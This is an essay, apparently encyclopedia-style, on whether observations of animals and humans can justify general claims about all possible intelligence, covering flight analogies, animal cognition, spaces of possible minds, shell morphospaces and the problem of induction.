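# Inferring general claims about all possible intelligence from observed biological cases

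## What is being inferred, and from which cases

Every intelligent system that anyone studied before the computer age was an animal, and evolution on a single planet produced all of them. People still use these animals, especially humans, to draw conclusions about what intelligence in general requires, what forms it can take, how hard it is to produce and whether a machine could have it. Biologists reason this way about life on other planets, philosophers about the nature of mind, and forecasters about artificial intelligence (AI). The animals are evidence, but the range of possible intelligent systems may be far wider than the range anyone has seen, so it is hard to tell which of the animals' features all intelligent systems would share.

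### The form of the inference

The inference starts from the premise that the observed cases, meaning the intelligent systems people have studied, have some feature F. F might be a component such as neurons, an ability such as prediction, a history of natural selection, or a quantity such as the energy a brain uses. People then conclude that any possible intelligent system has F, that an intelligent system probably has F, or that an intelligent system can have F. Extrapolation is applying a finding from the observed cases to others that differ from them in known or unknown ways.

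Flight is a convenient illustration because its outcome is known. For most of history, everything that flew on wings under its own power was an animal that flapped them. A single bird was an existence proof, an actual case showing that heavier-than-air flight is possible. But people who concluded that a flying thing must flap were wrong, and their mistake hindered work on human flight. Smithsonian Magazine's *How We Lifted Flight from Bird Evolution* (2020) recounts how Leonardo da Vinci designed a flapping machine, an ornithopter, and never built it. Peter Jakab, chief curator of the National Air and Space Museum, describes the urge to copy flapping as "the stumbling block" on the way to human flight.

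Other features of birds did carry over to aircraft. Inventors such as Otto Lilienthal built gliders with curved, motionless wings like those of a gliding bird. The Wright brothers steered by changing the angle of the wings on one side, an idea they confirmed by watching vultures circle, and modern aeroplanes still balance and turn by the same principle of unequal lift. Inventors could not have told from birds alone that the curved wing was essential and flapping was optional. Machines can also fly by flapping. Wood (2006), in *An Ornithopter flies, Davinci’s 500-year-old dream realized in Canada*, reported that a piloted flapping aircraft had stayed up for 14 seconds near Toronto, about a century after the Wrights had shown that an aeroplane could fly without flapping.

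The power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle was also a useful measurement. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo gathered figures on historical engines and found that powered flight arrived at around the time engines matched that ratio. He made the comparison a century after the event, though, and regards the parallel as only weak evidence about AI.

The inference matters because people have used facts about living things to argue that artificial general intelligence is near, that it is distant and that it is impossible. Kokotajlo's essay, which is about AI, has two invented characters argue over the human brain. One reasons that a brain is a giant neural network, so artificial networks of similar size, trained for about as long as a human lifetime, should soon do what people do. The other replies that brains learn from much less data, contain mechanisms with no counterpart in artificial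 networks, and took evolution billions of generations to produce, so AI of that kind is probably a long way off. Kokotajlo sides mostly with the optimist because evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient designs even where a crude one would do, so the brain would look just as intricate whether human-level AI were easy or hard to build. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from what organisms do and conclude that no algorithm can reach true general intelligence.

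### A working definition

Deciding which systems count as observed cases requires some idea of what intelligence is. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit humans, dogs, flies, robots and disembodied programs, without reference to particular senses, goals or hardware. Their survey *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) identifies three features that many existing definitions share: intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with its environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Together, these features give a usable working definition of intelligence as the capacity to reach goals across varied environments.

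No definition of intelligence is generally accepted. One reason is that the everyday word covers several abilities that can occur separately outside humans. Another is that, as Chen (2026) argues in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, a definition of such a word can be more or less satisfactory but hardly right or wrong. A narrower definition, such as one that requires language, limits the sample to humans and perhaps some machines, while a wider one, such as any capacity to sense, process and respond to information, adds single cells.

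A definition can also make a claim true by stipulation when it should be tested against the cases. Chen compares six definitions and favours one based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Under that definition, "every intelligent system makes predictions" is true without evidence from any animal. The working definition leaves the question open because it refers only to goals and environments, not to how a system reaches its goals.

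### The observed cases

Everyone accepts humans as a case of intelligence, and researchers usually measure other cases against them. The great apes are the closest to humans. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where a reward was. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the evidence against it was weaker than the evidence for it and changed their minds when it was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicts.

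Crows do comparable things with a very differently organised brain. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, eight birds received pieces that were each too short to reach some food. Four joined pieces into a working tool without being trained to, and one went on to make tools of three and four pieces. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, found that crows could choose a tool about ten minutes before they had a chance to use it. They also concede that two decades of research have produced no consensus on whether animals plan for specific future events.

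Elephants show how much a judgment of an animal's abilities can depend on the test. They have a reputation for memory and insight, and *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* lists tool use, innovative problem-solving and awareness of their own bodies among their abilities. Yet they did badly on an early test of self-restraint that required them to watch a person move food from a familiar place to a new one, and elephants rely less on sight than on smell, hearing and touch. *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* reports that they do show restraint when they have to take a roundabout route to food. Counting neurons would not have settled whether elephants have self-restraint. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but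 97.5% are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as a human's.

Octopuses are much more distant relatives, whose last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. An octopus has around 500 million neurons, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, and about two-thirds of them lie outside its brain. Working mainly from primates, other mammals and birds, many researchers had concluded that the demands of social life drive the evolution of large brains. Most octopuses, however, live alone and die young. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. It found larger brains in species that live in shallow water or on the seafloor, and no link between brain size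 and sociability. The finding is a correlation, and the researchers do not claim that habitat causes the difference. Still, the social explanation, which seemed to hold for large brains in general, now looks more like a rule for some of the groups researchers had studied.

Social insects make it unclear what counts as one case. A bee has roughly a million neurons, and social insects achieve much of what they do as colonies. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, observed that when longhorn crazy ants carry a large piece of food home together, some ants clear debris from the path ahead of it. An ant can do this without having encountered the load, so if anything here is anticipating the future, it may be the colony rather than the individual ant.

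Slime moulds are the most disputed of the living cases. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no neurons. *Decision-making without a brain* describes how it solves mazes and builds transport networks about as efficient as those human engineers design. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, credits it with memory, learning and decision-making. But *The Cosmic Zoo*, a paper on how likely complex life is to evolve, treats a nervous system as a prerequisite for intelligence, which excludes slime moulds however they perform in tests. A separate objection, from Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) in *Cognition spaces*, is that the maze walls in these experiments limit where the mould can grow, so the efficient path comes from the mould and the maze acting together. If slime moulds count as intelligent, the claim that every intelligent system has neurons is already false on Earth;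 otherwise, it holds for every living case on the list.

Humans drew up this list, and that has shaped it. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that comparative psychologists look in other species for capacities they know from themselves, such as planning, reasoning and self-control. They note that crows are called "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether humans are wingless crows. Researchers could easily overlook an animal that reached its goals by unfamiliar means. As a result, the observed cases look more alike than a fairer sample might.

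The living cases are also alike because they all descend from a single common ancestor, so for some statistical purposes they may amount to one case. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, speaks of the Earth's "N=1 ecosystem" and expects its products to be a tiny sample of the beings that are possible. Gaps in the sample are also hard to interpret. Solé and colleagues map known cognitive systems by features such as how much computation they perform and how they develop, and find large empty regions. For systems without brains, they attribute the gaps mostly to evolution and engineers not having got there yet, rather than to such systems being impossible.

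Since the 2010s there have also been artificial cases, chiefly large neural networks, in which training adjusts the connections between simple computing units until the whole network performs well. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, judged such systems still far from general intelligence and brittle outside the conditions they were built for. That judgement is now dated, since a single model can hold a conversation, write software and work through advanced mathematics. These systems are valuable as evidence because they have no parents and no metabolism. But they are not a fully independent second sample, because the artificial neuron began in the 1940s as a simplified model of a real one, and language models learn from human writing. Even if one counts them generously, there are few cases. Levin, in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, calls humans and today's AIs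 "just two data points" on a much larger spectrum.

### Three claims to test

Three claims about intelligence in general differ in strength and in the kind of support they have.

The possibility claim is that a machine can match human intelligence. People usually support it by pointing out that humans already exist. A brain is a physical object, so some arrangement of matter can do what a brain does, much as birds were proof that something heavier than air could fly. Concluding that people could build a machine that does the same requires a further step.

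The world-model claim is that every agent able to reach many different goals carries a predictive model of its environment. One can try to infer this from biology, where Solé and Seoane suggest that evolution may have favoured brains because prediction reduces the uncertainty an organism faces. The animal evidence is hard to assess because, as Barton and Barrett complain, researchers cannot agree on what would show that an animal has an internal representation of anything. *General agents contain world models* (2025) instead proves that if an agent's performance stays within a fixed margin of the best possible across a sufficiently varied set of goals, the agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also proves that one can recover this model from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant in its environment. *General Agents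 Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings where it does not, and to less general agents. The term "world model" is loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to anything from models of how an environment changes to programs that generate video.

The organism claim is that every generally intelligent system is a living organism. Roli and colleagues base their defense of it on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to an agent with particular goals. They argue that general intelligence involves finding new uses for things, such as by improvising a tool. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, and they hold that an algorithm cannot handle such an unlistable set of possibilities. They think organisms can because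 organisms build and maintain themselves and therefore have needs and goals of their own. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, also attributes the ability to set goals to self-manufacture.

The possibility claim and the organism claim are inferred from the same animals, but they cannot both be true if human intelligence counts as general and the machine in question is not alive. Some of the disagreement is about how to define general intelligence. Roli and colleagues include choosing one's own goals, whereas Legg and Hutter require only that a system reach its goals, wherever they came from.

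## Claims that something is possible, typical or universal

Generalisations from animals to all intelligence vary in strength: a feature may be called possible, typical or universal. It is possible if one intelligent system, anywhere, has it. A single example or exception doesn't settle whether most intelligent systems have it. The claim that all of them have it is false if one system lacks it, and no list of examples, however long, is enough to prove it.

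Claims about what is typical also need a weighting, meaning a rule for how much each case counts. One aeroplane is enough to show that something can fly without flapping, and so that not everything that flies flaps. Whether most flying things flap depends on the weighting. Nearly all of them do if each individual counts equally, because insects vastly outnumber aircraft, but almost none do if they are weighted by passengers carried. Choosing a weighting is harder for minds, because most possible minds do not exist.

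Of the three standing examples, the possibility claim is the one that a single machine could make true. The world-model claim and the organism claim are universal, but the world-model claim covers only agents that can reach many different goals, so it has fewer possible exceptions. One generally intelligent machine that was not alive would refute the organism claim. In practice, people would also have to agree that the machine was generally intelligent, and anyone who wants to keep a universal claim can refuse to count the exception.

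### Kinds of possibility

"Possible" is ambiguous. A mind is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it to exist and run on the matter, energy and time available. Evolution can reach it only through a chain of ancestors that each survived and reproduced. Engineers can build it only if they have the knowledge, materials and money, so what they can build changes from year to year.

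Not every mind that can be described is physically possible, and evolution has not produced everything that is. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, describes a mind with infinite computing power that solves any problem by trying every answer. The description may be consistent, but physics limits how much computation anything can do. Proteins show how much evolution has to leave out. They are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20^1000, or about 10^1301, possible chains of 1,000 amino acids. Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, note that our universe could never explore them all.

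Evolution and engineers can produce some of the same things, but each can also produce things the other cannot. Engineers make jet aeroplanes, which no animal lineage has come close to matching, and nobody can yet make a housefly from raw chemicals. What evolution can produce also depends on where it starts. McGhee (2015), in *Limits in the evolution of biological form*, proposes a search for life forms that could function on the moons Titan and Triton but that Earth's organisms could never develop into.

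The existence of humans proves that human intelligence is logically and physically possible and that evolution can produce it, but doesn't settle whether engineers can match it. Similarly, even if animals are good evidence that every intelligence that evolution produces has some feature, they may be poor evidence about the ones engineers could build.

### The counting argument

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, argued that people should avoid universal claims about minds because there are so many possible minds. The argument has four steps:

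1. Consider only the minds whose makeup someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer.
2. A trillion bits can take 2 to the power of a trillion different values, so there may be about that many such minds.
3. A universal claim is false if any of these minds is an exception, so it has that many chances to be false.
4. A claim that at least one mind has some property has, for the same reason, that many chances to be true.

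Yudkowsky concluded that one should resist saying either that all minds do something or that none do. He was mainly arguing against people who imagine themselves in an AI's place and assume it would act as they would.

The number of possible minds could be enormous even if most strings of bits describe nothing like a mind. The total number of strings, 2 to the power of a trillion, has about 301 billion digits. If only one string in 10^(1 billion) described a mind, the number of minds would still have about 300 billion digits.

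The step from many minds to many chances is more doubtful. Suppose there are N designs and each has a small probability p of being an exception, independently of the others. The probability that there are no exceptions at all is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

With a million designs and a p of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of exceptions is ten, and the universal claim has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being true. With Yudkowsky's N, even if p were as low as 1 in 10^100, the expected number of exceptions would still have about 301 billion digits. So if the designs are independent, even a tiny chance of an exception in each makes the universal claim almost certainly false.

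But Yudkowsky's trillion-bit designs may not be independent chances for a general claim to fail. There are infinitely many even numbers above two, and none is prime, because all are divisible by two. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. If Yudkowsky's designs are programs, none of them is an exception to the theorem, however many there are.

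One can add this to the calculation. Let q be the probability that some constraint makes the claim true of every design. The probability of the universal claim is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^N,

which never falls below q, however large N is. If q is 30%, allowing minds another trillion bits does not lower it. The argument is therefore a good reply to someone whose only support for a universal claim is that every animal so far has fitted it. It has little force against someone who can give a reason why no design could be an exception. The world-model claim has a reason of this kind, since it rests on a proof, and the defenders of the organism claim think they have one too.

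Some writers suspect that a single principle underlies all general intelligence, even though nobody has identified it. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a forum post, defends this idea and compares the principle to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and systems that work in very different ways meet this condition. The comparison makes it plausible that very different designs could have something deep in common, but it is not evidence that intelligent systems do.

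Designs can also be partly dependent, because many are near-copies of each other. Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many minds starts with a mind that has a favourite number and copies it repeatedly, raising the number by one each time. These minds differ, but on almost any question of interest they are a single case. Suppose that only 20 of the trillion bits affect whether a mind has some feature. There are then about a million relevantly different designs (2^20), and if each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being an exception, the universal claim is about 99.9% likely to be true. The claim's probability therefore depends on how many independent ways it can fail, which cannot be worked out from the length of the description.

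### Why a count is not a weighting

Yudkowsky's argument is about universal claims, which are easily confused with claims about what is typical. Even if human-like minds are a tiny share of all possible designs, it follows that a machine mind will probably be nothing like a human one only if every design is equally likely to come into existence, and there is no good reason to think so.

Treating all descriptions as equally likely has the odd result that a "typical" mind's description would be about as long as the limit allows, whatever limit one had picked. Half of all strings of up to a trillion bits, for example, have the maximum length, and 99.9% are fewer than ten bits short of it. Removing the limit does not help, because Yampolskiy's space of minds is infinite, and infinitely many minds cannot all have the same probability if the total must be one.

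The results also depend on what one counts. Suppose every program is a trillion bits long, but the computer ignores whatever follows the working part. A working part that is ten bits shorter than another then appears in 1,024 times as many programs, because ten more bits can take any value. Counting programs therefore favours simple minds, whereas counting distinct working parts favours complicated ones.

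Evolution does not produce all possible designs equally often either. It reuses and modifies what it has. The blog post *counting arguments and ai* observes that large counts of possible proteins mislead people about evolution because they treat every protein as unrelated to the others. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, and hands and feet have much the same bones in a different arrangement. Evolution may also be biased towards simple forms. *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) discusses models in which random mutation produces simple forms more often than complex ones, even without natural selection, because simple forms take less information to encode.

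A better weighting would depend on the process that produces the minds in question. For a forecast about AI, the minds that engineers are likely to build would count more, and for a question about life on other planets, the minds that evolution tends to produce would count more. A feature could easily be typical under one weighting and rare under the other.

### Maps of possible minds

The idea of a space of possible minds is older than the counting argument. According to Yampolskiy, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 that researchers from several disciplines describe the structure of such a space. Sloman thought it had many discontinuities, with no smooth gradation from one mind to another and no clear line between minds and things without minds. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain the differences by how the minds work.

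Yampolskiy's own version is closer to a list than a map. He reasons that if a mind is a physical process, it can be accurately simulated, so one can treat every mind as a program, every program as a string of bits and every string as a whole number. One could then in principle go through the whole numbers in order and keep those that encode minds. Rice's theorem implies that no general test can pick these out, so Yampolskiy suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on the test. The list makes the idea of "all possible minds" fairly precise, but neighbouring numbers need not encode similar minds.

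Other writers use axes. Yampolskiy quotes Ivan Havel, who imagines a space with one axis for every conceivable ability, some with numerical scales and others marking only whether the ability is present. The most developed recent attempt is *Cognition spaces* (2026), in which Solé and colleagues draw three separate spaces with three axes each:

| Space | Axes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Systems without nervous systems | Spatial complexity, computational complexity, role of development | Bacteria, slime moulds, robots made of living cells |
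| Animals with neurons, and artificial agents | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | Ant colonies, humans, robot swarms |
| Humans paired with AI | Complexity of the AI, human control over the interaction, depth of exchange | Early chatbots, language models, brain–computer interfaces |

For human–AI pairs, the diagram's caption lists the human's cognitive complexity as one axis, but the main text lists human control instead. A pair that is isolated on one version of the map could have close neighbours on the other.

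The spaces also show only the relative positions of systems. They are not metric, so the distances between systems have no meaning. Suppose two systems score 0.5 and 1 on an axis from 0 to 1, with nothing in between. Cubing every score keeps the order but moves the systems to 0.125 and 1, so the gap grows from half the axis to seven-eighths of it. The map can therefore show that a region is empty, but not how much of the space of possible minds is empty.

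The way an axis is defined can even create an empty region in a plot of systems. Solé and colleagues find that artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a large gap beside them. They define agency as the degree to which a system's own choices affect its continued existence. A program that people can copy, pause and restart scores low on agency however well it plans, so part of the gap comes from the definition.

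### What an empty region means

A region might appear empty because the minds that would fall there are impossible, because evolution and engineers have not reached them, or because they exist but nobody has looked for them. *Cognition spaces* is not entirely consistent about which explanation to expect. Its discussion of systems without neurons treats the gaps mainly as unexplored territory, but its closing discussion, which covers all three spaces, attributes gaps to "deep constraints and trade-offs".

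Solé and colleagues note that the part of the human–AI space with high complexity and rich conversation was largely empty for most of its history, until large language models filled it. Someone looking at that map in 2010 could have mistaken the gap for a limit on machines. There may also be minds that nobody has looked for. Solé and colleagues concede that researchers' assumptions come mostly from systems that have neurons and move in three-dimensional space, and that studies of unusual systems keep finding unexpected abilities.

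Biologists have worked on the same problem for decades with the shapes of shells, where they can measure more. Raup (1966), in *Geometric analysis of shell coiling; general problems*, described coiled shells with a few numbers: how fast the spiral widens with each turn, how far the coil sits from its axis, and how far it climbs along the axis, as a snail's does. A computer could then draw shells that nobody had found. Raup found real shells only in separate patches of the space of possible shells. Solé, in *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual*, points out that they should be spread through it fairly evenly if evolution had explored it freely over millions of years.

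Raup had an advantage over anyone mapping minds because he had a simple model of how shells grow. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* notes that he used this model to define the set of possible shells, instead of assuming that shape can vary equally in every direction. The empty regions therefore hold shells that a growing animal might conceivably make, at least if every combination of the model's parameters is possible. *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* quotes Raup making that assumption.

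Some of the gaps have a functional explanation. A clam's two valves need a working hinge, and Raup pointed out that the hinge would not work if successive turns of the shell overlapped, which rules out a large range of shapes for clams. Other apparent limits have turned out not to be absolute. Ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, mostly have shells whose successive turns touch. Shells whose turns don't touch are weaker and move less well through water, but Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015) note in *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* that some real shells have this form, including those of the ammonoids' probable ancestors.

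Mass extinctions offer a better test, because they empty much of the space and let evolution fill it again. Tendler and colleagues compared nearly 900 groups of ammonoids from three periods, each of which followed a mass extinction. On a plot of two shell measurements, each period's shells filled roughly the same triangle, and any two triangles shared between 71% and 84% of their combined area. If the region outside had been empty only because evolution had not got there yet, at least one recovery would probably have spread in a different direction. Tendler and colleagues think each corner of the triangle is the best shape for one task (saving shell material, swimming or growing quickly) and that the shells between them are compromises. The overlap is fairly strong evidence against pure chance, but the survivors of each extinction also inherited similar ways of growing, so it doesn't show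 whether shells outside the triangle would have worked badly or ammonoids were unable to grow them.

The biologist Pere Alberch proposed a thought experiment to test whether selection or development explains why some animal forms are missing. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* describes letting a population mate at random for generations, with as little natural selection as possible, and seeing which forms appear. If the missing forms appear, selection had been keeping them out, and if they do not, the animals' development probably cannot produce them. Malformed animals are a natural version of the experiment, since selection has not favoured their deformities. Alberch observed that even these "monsters" fall into orderly types, which suggests that development limits which forms can appear.

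An explanation for a gap is also only as reliable as the model behind it. Raup calculated which ammonoid shell would hold the most for a given amount of material, and no real species matched the result. This seemed to show that economy of material could not explain the shapes of real shells. In *Optimal designs of mollusk shells from bivalves to snails*, Okabe and Yoshimura (2017) traced the mismatch to the assumption that a shell thickens in proportion to its size, which makes an impossibly tight coil the best shape. When they let thickness increase more slowly than size, as measurements of ammonoids indicate it did, the best shapes resembled real clams, ammonoids and snails.

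Dera and colleagues tried something similar for living things in general, comparing silhouettes of 839 living species, from bacteria to trees, with more than 15,000 artificial shapes. The organisms filled about 0.04% of the space of shapes. They divide the rest into shapes that are unlikely and shapes that are likely but unrealised, and attribute the pattern to metabolism, mechanical strength and the bias towards simple forms. The fraction deserves little weight because it depends on which artificial shapes they drew, and they deliberately adjusted these to extend the limits of the space. They think the true fraction is probably even lower.

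Nobody has a comparable growth model for minds, or a fossil record of minds re-evolving after extinctions, but researchers can try to build something in an empty region. Solé and colleagues recommend hybrids of living tissue and machinery for this. A working hybrid would prove that its region was possible, but a failed one would prove much less, because the failure could be due to the serious engineering obstacles they expect. For example, genes that engineers add to a cell can set off unexpected and even lethal reactions.

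## When a single observed case can support a general claim

Nobody can survey all possible minds, so any claim about all of them has to go beyond the cases people have seen. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what could justify such a step. Leah Henderson's encyclopedia entry *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument using his example of bread, which people expect to nourish them because it has so far. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, because a loaf that looks the same could, without contradiction, poison whoever eats it. Experience cannot justify it without circularity, because arguing that past patterns will continue since they usually have assumes that the future resembles the past. Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume's problem has a solution. But it applies equally to every inference from the observed to the unobserved, so it doesn't explain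 why some are so much better than others.

### What counting cases can show

One natural thought is that an inference improves as favourable cases pile up. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turned this into a formula. Suppose nobody knows what proportion of cases have some feature, and every proportion from none to all is equally likely beforehand. If someone examines n cases and all of them have the feature, the probability that the next one has it too is

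(n + 1)/(n + 2).

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts Laplace's own illustration. Laplace believed that the Earth was 5,000 years old and that the sun had therefore risen 1,826,213 times. The formula gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

The same reasoning is much less encouraging about all cases than about the next one. Suppose there are N cases altogether. The number that have the feature could be anything from 0 to N, so before anyone looks, the probability that all N have it is 1/(N + 1). The probability that the first n all have it is, in the same way, 1/(n + 1). If all N have the feature then the first n certainly do, so dividing one probability by the other gives the chance that all N have it once the first n have turned out to:

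(n + 1)/(N + 1).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, after one favourable case out of 1,000, the next case has a two in three chance of having the feature. The chance that all 1,000 have it is only 2/1,001, or about 0.2%, up from about 0.1% before anyone looked. Someone would have to examine about 500 cases, all favourable, to reach an even chance. In Laplace's own example, a sun that has risen every day for 5,000 years has only about a 50% chance of rising every day for another 5,000. If the number of cases is unlimited, the probability that they all have the feature is zero, however many anyone has examined.

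As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan calculated that after 100 favourable cases, the odds are still 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being favourable. De Morgan accepted the arithmetic but thought such figures gave only the minimum probability of a favourable run, because people usually know more than the number of past cases. Someone who already has good reason to think that uniform laws govern a subject may learn as much from one case as another person would from many.

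In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving the general law a probability of its own from the start. If the law starts at 50%, and the other 50% is spread evenly over all possible proportions, one favourable case raises the law's probability to about 67%. The same observation can therefore leave someone about 0.2% or about 67% confident that all 1,000 cases have the feature. The difference comes entirely from what they believed beforehand, since the observation roughly doubles the odds of the general law in both calculations.

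A single favourable case less than doubles the odds of the law if the main alternative to "all" is "most". Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula by which one such case raises the odds by only a ninth if the alternative is a range of possible proportions averaging nine in ten. A single case therefore does very little to distinguish a claim about every intelligent system from a claim about typical ones.

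One case can still be nearly decisive if a person already knows that the cases are alike. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes a proposal by the statistician Harold Jeffreys to reserve extra probability for both extremes, "all" and "none". Suppose someone is 95% sure that the cases are uniform, but has no idea whether they all have the feature or all lack it. Each possibility starts at 47.5%. When one case turns out to have the feature, the probability that all of them do rises to 95%. The person is no more confident than before that the cases are alike, so that confidence has to come from somewhere else. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) concludes more generally, from similar considerations, that induction from perfect ignorance is impossible.

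### Background facts

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that information from outside the sample is what makes any inductive inference good. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth melts at 271°C.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax melts at 91°C.

The inferences about bismuth and wax have the same form and could rest on the same number of samples. Yet chemistry textbooks routinely rely on inferences like the one about bismuth, while the one about wax is fragile. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain this kind of difference would have solved the problem of induction.

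Norton uses a fact about chemistry to explain why one sample can support a general claim about the melting point of bismuth but not of wax. Samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, so the melting point of one sample of bismuth is very probably the melting point of the rest. Waxes are various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature. According to Norton's material theory of induction, every good inductive inference depends on some background fact like this, and no universal rule picks out the good ones. Norton argues that restricting a rule to "uniform" classes would not make it universal, because without facts about the particular class, "uniform" can only mean "such that the rule works".

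Background facts also determine which features carry over. Samples of bismuth share a melting point, but they need not share a shape. Even melting points can vary within an element, as they do among the several forms of sulfur, so Norton says only that elements are *generally* uniform. Similarly, people may be able to generalise from humans or crows to all intelligence for some features and not for others, and for each feature they need a reason to expect uniformity. No established fact about intelligent systems supports generalisation as strongly as the uniformity of elements does in chemistry, and it is an open question whether there could be such a fact about intelligence.

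Learning a background fact can also change what old evidence supports. Before modern chemistry, people had failed to turn inorganic matter into organic matter and lead into gold, and from these failures alone both might have looked impossible. Chemists later learned that they could make organic matter with the right method, but that no chemical process turns lead into gold. Likewise, a long run of failed attempts to build some kind of mind is weak evidence that such a mind is impossible, unless there is also an explanation of why the attempts had to fail.

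If the background facts are strong enough, together with the evidence they can prove the conclusion. Norton's example is Isaac Newton's work on gravity. Newton considered forces that weaken with some power of the distance from the Sun, and showed that the planets' nearly circular orbits would slowly rotate unless that power was two. The orbits don't rotate this way, so the force must follow an inverse-square law. The conclusion could still be wrong, but only if a premise or an observation is wrong. Norton regards this as progress, because people can investigate a particular premise, whereas it is hard to say how reliable inferring "all" from "some" is in general.

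A sceptic can ask how chemists know that elements are uniform. They inferred it from earlier observations and other background facts, which they had also inferred. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, summarises Norton's response to this regress, which is that tracing the inferences back uncovers the history of science. Norton concedes that it is unclear where the chain ends, perhaps in plain facts of experience, and argues only that nobody has shown that its ending is harmful. This doesn't fully answer Hume, but it helps explain why the inference about bismuth is better than most inferences about minds. Chemists could compare many elements before they relied on the uniformity of any one, and nobody has had a comparable range of independent minds to study.

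### Earth's life as a single sample

The common ancestor of all known organisms lived more than 3.5 billion years ago, according to *Origins of Life* (2017). A feature that all these organisms share may be something life needs, or something their ancestor happened to have. Biologists often write this single-sample problem as N = 1, where N is the sample size, not the total number of cases, as it was above.

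Shared ancestry can greatly reduce the number of independent cases. If 1,000 species have a feature and each counts as a separate case, Laplace's rule gives a 99.9% probability that the next one has it. If they all inherited the feature from one ancestor, they count as a single case, and the probability that an unrelated form of life has it drops to two in three. Even that figure holds only if life on Earth is a random draw from all possible life, which nobody can check.

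In *Universal Biology*, a philosophy dissertation, Mariscal (2014) explains that for nearly two thousand years naturalists assumed that living things regularly arose from non-living matter. On that view, each new kind of organism was an independent test of any general claim, and biologists could reasonably hope for laws as universal as those of physics. Louis Pasteur's work then undermined spontaneous generation, and Charles Darwin's theory connected the species by descent, so what had looked like many cases now looked like one. Darwin was cautious about inferring a single ancestor, and warned that the analogy behind that last step might be "a deceitful guide".

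The philosopher Carol Cleland thinks one example is too little to support a general theory of life. In *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?*, Cleland (2013) adds that there is positive evidence that life on Earth may be unrepresentative. Some of this evidence comes from biochemists and molecular biologists, who have established that life could differ significantly from Earth's at the molecular level (Cleland 2019, *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*). Cleland also complains that people have theorised about life mostly from plants and animals, which are rare and evolved late. Microbes are older, hardier and more diverse, and Cleland thinks any general principles are more likely to be found among them.

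Mariscal describes Cleland's thought experiment about a scientist who must discover the essential features of mammals by studying only zebras. The scientist might conclude that all mammals have hooves and stripes and walk on four legs, and she might ignore mammary glands because only females have them. Studying more zebras would not correct either mistake. Cleland makes a similar point about alchemists, who classed a solution of nitric acid and a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid as kinds of water because both were clear liquids that dissolved things. They could not have discovered that water is H₂O by studying what these liquids had in common with water.

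Mariscal replies, first, that many scientists would be fascinated to find that half of a population had one set of traits and the other half a complementary set, so they might well study the mammary glands. Second, mammals are an awkward group to choose, because only their common origin unites them. A scientist who failed to identify their essential features might still discover generalisations about some other grouping, such as large grazing animals. Finally, the scientist could work out that vision is an adaptation and that grass supplies the zebras' energy, and infer that similar creatures under similar ecological pressures would adapt similarly.

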